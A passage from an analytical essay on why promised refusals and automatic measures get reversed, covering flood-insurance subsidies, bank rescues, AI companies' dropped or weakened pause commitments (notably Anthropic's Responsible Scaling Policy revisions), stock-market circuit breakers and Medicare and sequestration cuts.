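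Premiums on second homes began rising by 25 percent a year in January 2013. From that October, people who had bought a subsidised house since the act passed had to pay the full rate at once. This hurt sellers too, since buyers offer less for a house with a much larger insurance bill. Only about 8 percent of policyholders faced immediate increases, according to a 2013 study by the Government Accountability Office, but that was roughly 440,000 policies. Many other owners feared that new maps would move them into a more expensive zone.

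Louisiana senator Mary Landrieu had opposed the act before it passed. The Louisiana business group Greater New Orleans, Inc. organised a national coalition against the increases, and representatives of home builders and estate agents testified before Congress in the autumn of 2013. Maxine Waters, whose name is on the act, said she would never have drafted it if she had known what it would do. In March 2014 Congress restored many of the subsidies and slowed the remaining increases.

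Most of the reversal was reneging. Homeowners had a fair complaint that some maps overstated their risk, but that justified correcting the maps and refunding people who had paid too much, not bringing back subsidies for houses whose risk nobody disputed. The size of the bills was no surprise either, since Landrieu had warned about it in advance.

Knowles and Kunreuther think that most people without flood insurance consider a flood too unlikely to worry about. In one laboratory experiment, many people would pay nothing to insure against an improbable loss. The Samaritan's dilemma therefore explains less of this case than one might expect, since a firm refusal of aid would mainly persuade people who had skipped insurance because they counted on a rescue. On coastal Long Island, the share of owners with flood insurance was mostly between 5 and 15 percent before Hurricane Sandy struck in October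 2012. Congress then provided $50.7 billion in relief, on top of extra borrowing to pay insurance claims. Ron DeSantis, a new congressman from Florida, voted against the borrowing because nothing offset it, but he agreed that people with insurance should have their claims paid.

Risk-based pricing has since returned more slowly. The 2014 law limited yearly increases to 18 percent for most main homes. In October 2021 the agency that runs the programme began using Risk Rating 2.0, a method that calculates each property's risk individually. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2023 that the median premium was $689 and would have to reach $1,288 to cover the full risk. Because of the limits, it expected that 95 percent of policies would take until 2037 to reach full price, and that the programme would collect about $27 billion too little in the meantime. Louisiana and nine other states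 sued in 2023 to stop Risk Rating 2.0.

An annual rise of 18 percent doubles a premium in a little over four years, so slower increases eventually bring premiums to the same level. This approach is expensive, and people who buy cheap policies today may still underestimate their risk. But it has lasted longer than the 2012 increases did, probably because it never gives a large group of voters a bill they can't afford in a single year.

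### Refusals that officials could live with

In each of these cases, the government had promised to refuse a rescue but had not provided a tolerable way to do so. American officials could either cover every depositor or leave start-ups unable to pay their staff and risk runs on other banks. Congress could charge homeowners sums that some could not pay or bring back the subsidy. Credit Suisse's bail-in came closest to a usable alternative, but it still needed public lending, and the officials who had to order it did not trust it to work.

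The British authorities had better choices when Silicon Valley Bank's British subsidiary got into trouble. On 10 March 2023 the Bank of England announced that it intended to put the subsidiary into insolvency. The announcement attracted buyers, and HSBC bought it for £1 by Monday 13 March. The American parent lost its shares, but customers kept their deposits. The sale was much easier than saving Credit Suisse because the subsidiary was small and provided no service that the British financial system depended on.

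Switzerland is now trying to give itself more options for a crisis at UBS, since there is no larger Swiss bank to buy it. AWP's *Finma genehmigt Stabilisierungsplan der UBS* (2026) reported that FINMA approved the bank's recovery plan in November 2026 and found a bail-in workable, but only with extensive public lending. FINMA also wants clear legal powers to order a sale of the whole bank or parts of it.

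A bank that sells parts of itself in a crisis usually has to sell them cheaply. UBS must now hold 45 francs of its shareholders' money against losses for every 100 francs it has invested in its foreign subsidiaries. If it had to sell a subsidiary worth 100 francs for 50, the loss would exceed that money by 5 francs. The upper house of parliament voted 29 to 16 in September 2026 to raise the requirement to 90 francs, while the government wanted 100. Bloomberg's *UBS Vows to Keep Fighting Swiss Capital Push After Vote Defeat* put the extra capital at about $16 billion.

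UBS says that the rule would make it less competitive and has hinted that it might move abroad. Like the American homeowners, it knows exactly what the reform will cost, but it is fighting the law before it takes effect. A committee of the lower house backed the 90 percent rule by a narrow majority on 24 November, according to Reuters' *Swiss parliamentary committee backs 90% capital plan for UBS*. The full house is due to debate it on 16 December, and any change would send the bill back to the upper house and delay a decision into 2027.

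## How AI companies have treated their promises to pause

An AI company that promises to pause usually decides for itself whether it is time to do so. By contrast, when Credit Suisse failed, a regulator, a central bank, a government and later several courts all had some say in what happened. Anthropic made the best-known promise to pause in 2023 and withdrew it in 2026, having never paused under it.

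### The promise and its exception

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, matched models to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 applied to the models of the time. ASL-3 was for more dangerous models, such as those that could help people with modest resources and skill make chemical or biological weapons, and required better protection against misuse and theft. The company left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how such policies change, quotes the policy's central sentence, which committed Anthropic to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build models outpaced its ability to meet the safety rules.

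*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, describes an exception in a footnote under which Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" (Williams and Freund, 2026). The footnote's example was a "clearly bad actor" building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, at a time when AI could help prevent it.

Version 2, in October 2024, softened the promise. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready, Anthropic would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, could approve quicker or simpler measures that gave the same assurance. As late as version 2.2, Anthropic kept a narrower promise to pause training on any model at least as capable as one that required ASL-3 security, until that security was in place. The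 changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes version 2 as maintaining the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Zhu found nothing in Anthropic's account telling readers that the original promise to pause had become a promise to act promptly.

The exception grew at the same time. In 2023 it had applied only when a bad actor was about to cause a catastrophe. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes the 2024 clause, which allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another leading developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic's own models would then add little to the danger. In return, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk, including its own part in it, and press the US government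 to regulate.

In May 2025, the month it first put ASL-3 safeguards into use, Anthropic also weakened its definition of ASL-3 security. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The company argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the weapons threat came mainly from large numbers of users getting past its filters. This argument is about the danger itself and may well be right, but Anthropic made it just as it had to meet the standard.

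| Version | If safeguards were not ready | How rivals' conduct mattered |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Pause scaling or delay release | Could excuse Anthropic only in an extreme emergency |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (from October 2024) | Reduce the risk promptly; pause training of more capable models if security fell short | Could excuse Anthropic if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards |
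| 3.0 (February 2026) | No general promise to pause | Anthropic delays only if it clearly leads, or if all its close rivals have strong safeguards that it has yet to match |

### What replaced the pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The difference is largest for AI that could do the work of top research teams. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a system make a strong argument that not even a team backed by a leading state could use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its internal AI development and systematic tests of its models' behaviour. It says it "cannot commit" to following the recommendations on its own. It kept its existing ASL-3 protections as an unconditional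 commitment.

Two new kinds of document are supposed to make up for the lost promise. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals, which Anthropic says are not "hard commitments", and Anthropic will grade its own progress toward them. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, cover all publicly available models and any internal models that pose significant extra risks. Anthropic must explain in these reports why it thinks the benefits justify the dangers. If a report relies heavily on the argument that rivals would create most of the danger anyway, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve it.

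Anthropic must have outsiders review a Risk Report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. "Highly capable" is a demanding standard, which for now means that the model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two cases. If it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has good safeguards, it will delay until its own are at least as good. If only one competitor adopts a better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will try to match it but will not necessarily delay.

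Anthropic has revised the policy several times since. According to its public version history (Anthropic, 2026), version 3.1, in April, clarified that the company could still pause whenever it saw fit, which a company without any policy could also do. Version 3.2 let the Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, and version 3.3, in May, revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had released version 3.4 by July. None of the changes listed for versions 3.1 to 3.3 restored the promise to pause.

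### The case for dropping it

Anthropic mainly argues that pausing alone might make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. In the inequality, this means that s, the share of the harm that the promiser can avert, might even be negative. The earlier promiser faces a harm of 40, gives it a weight of 0.5 and would lose 10 by acting. If pausing made the harm a tenth worse, the first term would be 0.5 × (−0.1) × 40 = −2, so penalties and loss of reputation would have to total 12 before the promiser would pause.

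Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the Carnegie primer on if-then commitments, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the work on version 3.0. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) gives a fuller case for the new version than the company did, and partly concerns how the promise to pause affected people inside Anthropic. By his account, everyone knew that declaring a model past one of the higher thresholds could force a pause and badly damage the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the dangerous abilities, or that the safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls, but he expected the pressure to grow.

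Karnofsky also thinks the higher standards were out of reach. People generally understood ASL-4 and ASL-5 to require protecting model weights from state-backed hackers, and Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. The think tank RAND has described its highest security standard as "currently not possible". With such targets, he writes, staff could either try projects that were unlikely to succeed or make ordinary improvements and hope the deadline didn't arrive.

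Another of Karnofsky's arguments concerns what he calls the grey zone, in which a company can show neither that a model is safe nor that it is dangerous. Anthropic (2026) gives biology as the example in its announcement of the new policy. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had come out by the time such studies finished. Karnofsky expects companies to spend a long time in this zone. He thinks a company that paused there would look "deluded and over-alarmist", while its competitors would find it easier to raise money and hire.

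He can imagine circumstances in which pausing alone would be right, but he has little confidence that anyone can define them in advance. He also says that a voluntary pause was never a core aim of these policies. In 2023 he had worked on the idea with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and METR's introduction to it suggested an escape clause in case cautious developers slowed down while others rushed ahead.

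Karnofsky credits the old policy with achievements such as Anthropic's filters against weapons-related requests. He believes Anthropic would not otherwise have built them to the same standard, because the work needed help from many teams with other priorities. He concludes that public goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable, just as a runner does better chasing a personal record than a world record. The example only partly supports him, because the filters were achievable but were also a condition for releasing models, and the Roadmap's goals are not.

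Karnofsky's claim about distorted judgement is the most useful part of his case, because few outsiders could have seen it. He wanted the change, but such distortion is also what one would expect when the people who declare a threshold crossed must bear the consequences. Anthropic could have removed that pressure without dropping the consequences, by letting someone else make the declaration. Karnofsky answers that suitable reviewers barely exist, since many people with the right expertise have social or financial ties to Anthropic's staff. That is a serious practical difficulty, but it is also a reason to start developing such reviewers early.

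### What the critics say was lost

Oliver Habryka, who helps run the online forum LessWrong, thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it. But he criticizes Anthropic's employees for having presented it as a binding promise. He recalls them telling him more than a dozen times that it committed the company in advance so that it could not back out later. Some said they were ready to pause if they could not protect the models from state-backed hackers. When he objected that no company could become that secure on that schedule, most of them dismissed him.

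In one public exchange, a critic wrote that Anthropic's policy did not make clear when the company would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, answered that the conditions were "very clear" and called such criticism lazy. After version 3.0 of the policy came out, Hubinger said he had been describing what the policy contained and had not meant that it would never change. Habryka replied that someone who can change a commitment at any time has not committed to anything.

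Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic gained from this impression, since people joined the company, supported it or stopped criticising it partly in the belief that it would stop if things became dangerous. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, another critic quoted there, adds that Anthropic's staff used the promise to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to consider strict regulation. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, agreed that the early text and many employees' statements had made the promise sound much firmer than it was, that this showed "pretty poor judgement", and that it had played some role in recruitment. He did not accept that the promise had harmed the prospects for regulation, because he saw voluntary promises as a way of getting such rules into law.

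If the critics are right, this is an example of time inconsistency, because Anthropic withdrew the promise after it had already gained trust and recruits from it.

Mowshowitz and Karnofsky also disagree about the anger. Karnofsky wants people to judge each revision on its merits and not assume that loosening a commitment is dishonourable. Mowshowitz answers that the prospect of this anger was the only thing enforcing the promise. The anger is R in the inequality. Karnofsky is right that people who punish every change will also punish good ones. But if they stop punishing changes that relieve a company of a burden, the company's only reason to keep a burdensome promise is its own concern about the harm.

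Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to view it more favourably. They think Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the escape clause when the time came, or dropped it openly. They prefer the last option, because a promise that a company won't keep misleads the public. They still see several drawbacks. Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies, and Anthropic will largely be grading its own work. They add that if no company can act alone, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation than it has.

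### Reneging or revision?

The drawbacks of pausing while rivals continued were foreseeable in 2023. METR's introduction discussed them, and Anthropic wrote an exception about reckless rivals into the first version of its policy. Karnofsky himself says the poor prospects for regulation were also well known by 2026.

Anthropic did learn, however, that danger was harder to measure than it had expected. In 2023 it thought it would recognise when a model crossed a dangerous threshold, but it then spent months unable to tell. That was a good reason to rewrite the thresholds but a weaker reason to drop the halt, because a promise to stop unless the safeguards are adequate is most useful when nobody can be sure how dangerous a model is. Karnofsky replies that pausing while the danger is uncertain would persuade nobody else to stop, but this is again an argument about rivals, whose behaviour was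 no surprise.

Anthropic does fairly well on timing. It announced the main change openly, explained it at length, and had not declared that any model had reached a level that would force a pause. But it was getting closer to that level. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of two thresholds for automating AI research, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Crossing that threshold would have required a written case about the risks of misaligned models. Karnofsky thought the higher thresholds might force the company to stop.

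On balance, Anthropic revised its promise when it changed the thresholds and reneged when it withdrew the pause, though it did so in the least damaging way, early and in public. Someone who regards the escape clause as part of the promise could object that Anthropic withdrew very little, because version 2 already allowed it to continue once a rival was careless enough.

This objection leaves out a change in the burden of proof. Under version 2, Anthropic had to keep to its safeguards unless it could identify a dangerous rival that lacked equivalent ones. Under version 3.0, it may go ahead unless it has clear evidence that no rival is close, or strong evidence that all its close rivals are being careful. Williams and Freund similarly say that Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and loosen them if others were lax, and now starts from weaker ones and tightens them if others are strict.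 Karnofsky says that it is very hard to know how capable rivals' models are or how well those rivals protect them. Uncertainty is therefore normal, and under version 2 it counted in favour of stopping.

### OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. At the Critical level, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has suitable safeguards. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out that OpenAI does not promise to withdraw a model already in use. They also note that it describes the security measures for High models in detail but not those for Critical ones, so outsiders have no clear standard for judging when a halt may end.

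The framework also has a clause on rivals, which OpenAI added in version 2 and listed in its changelog. It allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. The clause is narrower than Anthropic's in one respect, because OpenAI has to wait for a release, which anyone can see, whereas Anthropic could act on a belief that a rival was about to cross a threshold. Someone must still judge whether the rival's model is that dangerous and whether its safeguards are comparable.

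In 2026 OpenAI rated its model GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cyber capability. This is some evidence against the worry that no company would ever declare its own highest threshold crossed. The rating alone does not show whether OpenAI kept its promise, which allowed development to continue once the safeguards were in place. The answer depends on when OpenAI concluded that the model was Critical, which safeguards it had by then, and whether it stopped work in the meantime. If it relied on the clause about rivals, it would also matter which release it had in mind.

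### What twelve companies promise about halting

Most companies have promised less than Anthropic and OpenAI. Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria taken largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, OpenAI came second at 33 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

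One criterion was whether the company has a clear policy of putting development on hold when its safeguards fall short. No company scored above 50 percent on it. Four reached that mark, each with a different weakness:

- OpenAI made no promise about models already in use.
- Anthropic promised to pause training in some circumstances but used softer language about releases. The score is for version 2.2, before it dropped the pause.
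- Meta promised to stop if its safeguards failed, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. A model as dangerous as one already on the market might not count.
- xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system", which leaves it free not to.

The other eight scored 25 percent or less.

These scores rate companies' written policies, not how carefully the companies act. The standard is deliberately high, and SaferAI had helped one of the twelve companies, G42, write its framework. But the wording of a promise to halt matters a great deal, because a company that wrote that it "may" halt can carry on without breaking its word.

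Clauses that let a company lower its safeguards because of its rivals can also trigger one another. Google DeepMind, like Anthropic and OpenAI, now lets a comparison with competitors inform its release decisions. Suppose three companies each allow themselves to lower their safeguards if a rival operates without them. A fourth company that never made any promise can then give all three a reason to do so. Once one of the three has lowered its safeguards, the other two can also cite that company as a reason to lower theirs, even if the fourth later adopts safeguards.

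### The promises to the White House

Companies have a mixed record even on promises much less demanding than a pause. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, including ones to test models for dangers, share information about risks and label AI-generated content. None was a promise to pause. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the eight into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

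The sixteen companies that had signed by then scored 53 percent on average, ranging from 83 percent for OpenAI to 13 percent for Apple. They did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17 percent and eleven scored zero. Anthropic later said that protecting weights at the highest level was too hard to do alone.

A company that scored zero here published too little evidence to show that it kept its word, but it may still have done so. Firms have good reasons not to describe their defences to thieves, and only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. Some signatories build few models of their own. Wang and colleagues conclude only that the White House created no way of checking whether companies kept their commitments, and they recommend that companies publish an account of what they have done, for example six months after signing. Without these accounts,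 R stays small for all of them, because the public cannot tell which companies quietly kept their promises and which ignored them.

### Changes that readers could not see

Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause made headlines, but most changes to companies' frameworks attract much less attention. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected every available public version of twelve developers' frameworks. Seven of them had published more than one version. Zhu compared twelve pairs of successive versions, covering 710 commitments, and recorded whether each commitment had been strengthened, weakened, removed, moved elsewhere or added. A change counted as material if it altered, for example, the threshold, the strength of the obligation or what the company had to do as a result.

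Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75 percent) weakened the commitment, removed it, or moved it out of the framework. These changes varied in size. Google DeepMind had set one threshold at AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" from 2020 to 2024 rates. It dropped the figure and the dates, and said it had "sharpened" its definitions. Meta changed its response to a high-risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and said so in its changelog. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions.

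Zhu then examined what readers could learn from the company's own account of each revision, such as a changelog or an announcement. The eight pairs that came with an account contained 392 material changes, including additions. For 64 percent of these changes, the account did not make clear both which commitment had changed and in which direction. For 30 percent, it did not even mention the kind of commitment involved. So for about a third of the changes, the company mentioned the kind of commitment without giving both details.

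Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy contained 86 material changes. Anthropic explained at length why it was giving up unilateral commitments, but its account omitted 27 of the changes, even by a lenient standard. One of these was the removal of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic publishes a redline, a copy with every edit marked, for most of its revisions, but not for this one, the largest.

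The study has serious limits. Claude models, which Anthropic makes, did the first round of coding and most of the checks. Zhu, who wrote the coding rules, reviewed the disputed cases, but no second person coded the documents independently. The models' codes matched Zhu's final codes well on whether a change was material and in which direction it went. They matched much less closely on whether a company had fully or only partly announced the change, the distinction that separates the 64 percent figure from the 30 percent figure.

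The 75 percent figure also depends on how Zhu counted changes. Zhu treated any change that went in both directions as a weakening, and leaving those out lowers the figure to 70 percent. The 75 percent figure also excludes 173 new commitments. With those included, weakenings make up about 48 percent of all material changes. Every commitment counts equally, so Microsoft's decision to discuss its framework once a year instead of twice has the same weight as the loss of a promise to pause.

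On the strict standard, companies failed to identify 70 percent of weakenings and 52 percent of improvements, but on the lenient standard the difference almost disappears. This does not suggest deliberate concealment, and Zhu does not allege it. People who write changelogs may be keener to describe what they have just added than what they have removed.

Zhu proposes that companies should have to list every material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthens or weakens that commitment. A redline would be the easiest way to comply. Californian and European rules already require companies to explain changes to their frameworks, but a company can do so in general terms without identifying each promise it altered. When Anthropic released version 3.1, it described its two main edits as clarifications that did not significantly change the substance. Zhu found five material changes, four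 of which weakened commitments, and the redline marked all five.

Such a list would take little work, and it would raise R for the many small changes that currently have no consequences for a company because nobody notices them. It would have done less to protect the promise to pause in 2026, since Anthropic itself announced that it was dropping the promise and went ahead despite the criticism. It might have mattered more in October 2024, when Anthropic replaced the original pause with a promise to act promptly and widened the escape clause. Critics would then have known, more than a year before Anthropic gave up the promise, that it was getting weaker.

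## Measures that start automatically

Anthropic could drop its promise to pause by publishing a new policy, because no pause had begun and nobody outside the company had to agree. Reneging is harder when a measure starts automatically at an agreed danger sign and continues until somebody stops it. American officials avoided cutting off aid to Egypt by saying nothing, but if the cutoff had been automatic, their silence would have let it go ahead. Anyone who wants to stop an automatic measure has to act, usually in public and often with other people's consent.

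The political effort needed to stop an automatic measure adds to the left side of the inequality, as a penalty would. In the earlier example, the promiser who could avert only 30 percent of the harm needed 4 from penalties and loss of reputation before it would act. If stopping the measure would take effort worth 5, the measure goes ahead. The effort required depends on who can stop the measure. German state leaders could not cancel the federal brake of April 2021, whereas a regulator that can suspend its own rule in an evening needs hardly any effort.

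### Trading halts in New York

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, fell 22.6 percent. The exchanges responded with market-wide circuit breakers, which stop all trading for a set time after a steep fall, before the market runs out of buyers. The current rule dates from 2012 and is based on how far the S&P 500, a broader index, has fallen from the previous day's close.

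| Fall in the S&P 500 | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7 percent | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13 percent | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 20 percent | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

A computer checks the index every second, and each of the 15-minute halts can happen only once a day. In March 2020, as the coronavirus spread, the 7 percent halt took effect on four days.

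| Date | Halt began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

These figures come from the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges wrote with advice from large trading firms. More than 9,000 shares and funds stopped trading on time, but the Chicago exchange that trades S&P 500 futures waited for word on a conference call and stopped its contracts by hand about a minute late.

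Nobody had to decide when to halt trading. Anyone who wanted to prevent a halt would have had to change, within minutes, a rule shared by every American exchange, and would have gained very little because trading resumed 15 minutes later. The effort of reneging and the low C both protected the rule.

The exchanges needed several attempts to arrive at this design. Their 1988 rule halted trading when the Dow fell by 250 points, which was about 12 percent at the time. By 1997 they had raised the trigger to 350 points, but the index had risen so much that 350 points was only 4.5 percent. On 27 October 1997 the Dow fell that much and trading stopped for half an hour. Trading resumed at 3:06 p.m., the Dow fell another 200 points, and at 3:30 it hit the next trigger, which closed the market for the day.

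Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American market regulator, noted that the Dow had fallen by as much on 11 earlier days since 1945. The industry concluded that the triggers were too low and too close together, and that the prospect of an early close may have added to the selling. In 1998 the exchanges switched to percentage triggers, set at falls of 10%, 20% and 30%.

### China's four days

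On 1 January 2016, China's securities regulator introduced a circuit breaker with much the same faults. It tracked the CSI 300, an index of large mainland companies, which had fallen 45 percent in three months the previous summer. A 5 percent move in the index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent move closed the market for the day.

On 4 January, the first trading day, the index reached the 5 percent trigger at 1:12 p.m. and the 7 percent trigger at 1:33, less than seven minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January it reached them at 9:42 and 9:58 a.m., so investors could trade for only about 13 minutes all day. The regulator suspended the rule that evening. Its spokesman said the circuit breaker had not been the main cause of the slump but had done more harm than good, according to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016).

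Investors had other reasons to sell that week. BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's research institute, noted in *Chinese stock markets nosedive* (2016) that a six-month ban on share sales by major shareholders was about to expire. But it also calculated that the new rule would have suspended trading 20 times in the previous summer alone. In the United States, the S&P 500 fell 7 percent during the day only 16 times between 1962 and early 2021.

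The gap between the triggers mattered too. When the Chinese market reopened after a 5 percent fall, investors knew that a further fall of 2 points would stop them from selling until the next day. The second American trigger was 6 points below the first, and it halted trading for only another 15 minutes. If the American rule had closed the market for the day after a 9 percent fall, 2 points below its first trigger, the falls of March 2020 would have closed it on three of the four days.

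China's rule started automatically, but the body that had written it could cancel it without asking anyone, and it did a lot of harm almost at once. The suspension was mostly a justified revision, because the regulator had seen the rule make trading worse. But the regulator could have learned beforehand how often the rule would halt trading by running the same check on the previous summer's prices as BOFIT did.

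### Whether a nearby halt speeds up selling

Economists suspect that a rule that closes the market when an index falls too far can speed up the fall, which they call the magnet effect. An investor who plans to sell half her shares now and half this afternoon has a reason to sell them all now if the market may close before then. When many investors do this, their selling pushes the index down to the level that closes the market.

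The best Chinese evidence comes from Jian, Zhu and colleagues, in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*. They studied second-by-second futures prices from the four days the rule was in force. As the index neared a trigger, neither the chance of a further fall nor ordinary volatility changed much, but sudden price jumps became more likely. Investors demanded more immediate trades, while the supply of offers to trade with them stayed the same. They found no such link in a control period without circuit breakers, when the index also moved enough to have caused a halt. The comparison is sensible, but it rests on very few days in a nervous market.

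*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion from theory. In its model, volatility rises sharply as the market nears a halt, which makes the halt more likely. The paper also reports data consistent with this. According to MIT Sloan, where Chen works, a circuit breaker also generally lowers share prices in the model.

The American exchanges disagree that circuit breakers draw prices down to the halt levels. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group noted that in March 2020 the S&P 500 kept falling after each 7 percent halt but never reached the next level, 13 percent, and concluded that neither level was pulling prices toward it. Research by the World Federation of Exchanges, the industry's trade body, found that traders held back just before the halts. BNN Bloomberg's *Stock tumult dredges up memories of COVID trading halts in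 U.S* (2025) reported that the index fell by as much as 5.97 percent during one day in April 2025, short of the 7 percent that triggers a halt.

The working group's argument is weak for the 7 percent trigger. Three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, after futures had already fallen by their overnight limit, so traders had hardly any time to rush to sell before the halt. Continued price falls after a halt are also not evidence of whether sellers rushed before it. The argument is stronger for the 13 percent trigger, which the index approached on 16 March but did not reach. Nobody has data on the 20 percent trigger, the only one that closes the market for the day.

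These findings are compatible because investors have a strong reason to hurry if the next trigger is close and would stop them from trading until the next day, but little reason if it would make them wait 15 minutes. The magnet effect is therefore probably real, but its strength depends on how much people lose when the measure starts.

### Doctors' fees and the cuts of 2013

The US Congress has tried to bind itself with automatic measures. In 1997 it adopted a formula, the sustainable growth rate, for the fees that Medicare, the federal health insurance for older Americans, pays doctors. The formula tied total spending on doctors to economic growth, so that fees would fall if spending rose faster than the economy.

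Congress let a cut of about 5 percent in Medicare's payments to doctors take effect in 2002, then blocked every later one. I.M. Matters' *What did 11 years, 16 patches and $154 billion get us?* (2014), from a physicians' society, counted 16 overrides. A 17th law that spring postponed a 24 percent cut for a year, according to *CBO report cost of SGR fix increasing* from AASM, the professional body for sleep doctors. The cut had grown so large because the formula tried to recover the money that earlier overrides had let through, so each override made the next one harder to refuse.

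In April 2015 Congress repealed the formula, by 392 votes to 37 in the House and 92 to 8 in the Senate. It replaced the formula with fixed yearly changes to fees (American Medical Association, *History of Medicare Conversion Factor Under the SGR*).

Yet the formula pushed Congress to save money elsewhere, even though its cuts never came. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *Sustainable Growth Rate Chartbook* (2015) put the total cost of the overrides at $175 billion and the savings that Congress made to pay for them at $165 billion. Congress might have made some of those savings anyway, and the committee's totals extend the official estimates beyond ten years. Still, legislators had to find the money before they could spare doctors. They mostly gave up this discipline when they repealed the formula. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the repeal law would add $141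 billion to deficits over a decade.

Congress does let some Medicare cuts take effect. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congress Has Allowed Most Previous Medicare Cuts to Take Effect* points out that the formula was supposed to provide only $12 billion of the $394 billion in Medicare savings planned in 1997. Nobody who voted for it then was agreeing to a 24 percent cut, so the repeal looks partly like revision rather than abandonment. But the early overrides stopped cuts of about 4 or 5 percent, which were much closer to what Congress had agreed to.

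The across-the-board cuts of 2013 went differently. In August 2011 Congress told a committee of six Democrats and six Republicans to agree on at least $1.2 trillion of deficit reduction over ten years. If it failed, automatic cuts would fall equally on defence and other programmes. This was meant to be unpleasant enough to make both parties compromise. They didn't, and after a two-month postponement the cuts began on 1 March 2013, taking about $85 billion from that year's budget.

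Democrats wanted to replace the cuts partly with higher taxes, while Republicans wanted to cut other programmes instead. An example with invented figures for what each party would lose illustrates why they reached a stalemate.

| What Congress could do | Loss to Democrats | Loss to Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the automatic cuts in place | 10 | 10 |
| Replace them with higher taxes | 3 | 14 |
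| Replace them with cuts to benefits | 14 | 3 |
| Shrink them, and pay with fees and later savings | 8 | 8 |

Both parties dislike the automatic cuts, but each prefers them to the other's replacement. The cuts stay in place until the parties find a bargain like the one in the last row. In December 2013 they agreed on one that restored $63 billion over two years. Further deals added about $80 billion for 2016 and 2017, almost $300 billion for 2018 and 2019, and about $320 billion for 2020 and 2021. By then the parties had largely stopped looking for equal savings, and they agreed more easily.

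Overriding the doctors' cuts was simpler because neither party wanted them and the savings to pay for each override were small enough to find. Congress eased part of the 2013 cuts for similar reasons. In April, furloughs of air traffic controllers began to delay flights across the country, and within a week Congress let the aviation agency move up to $253 million to end the furloughs. Passengers from every state were complaining, and no one had to give up anything important in exchange.

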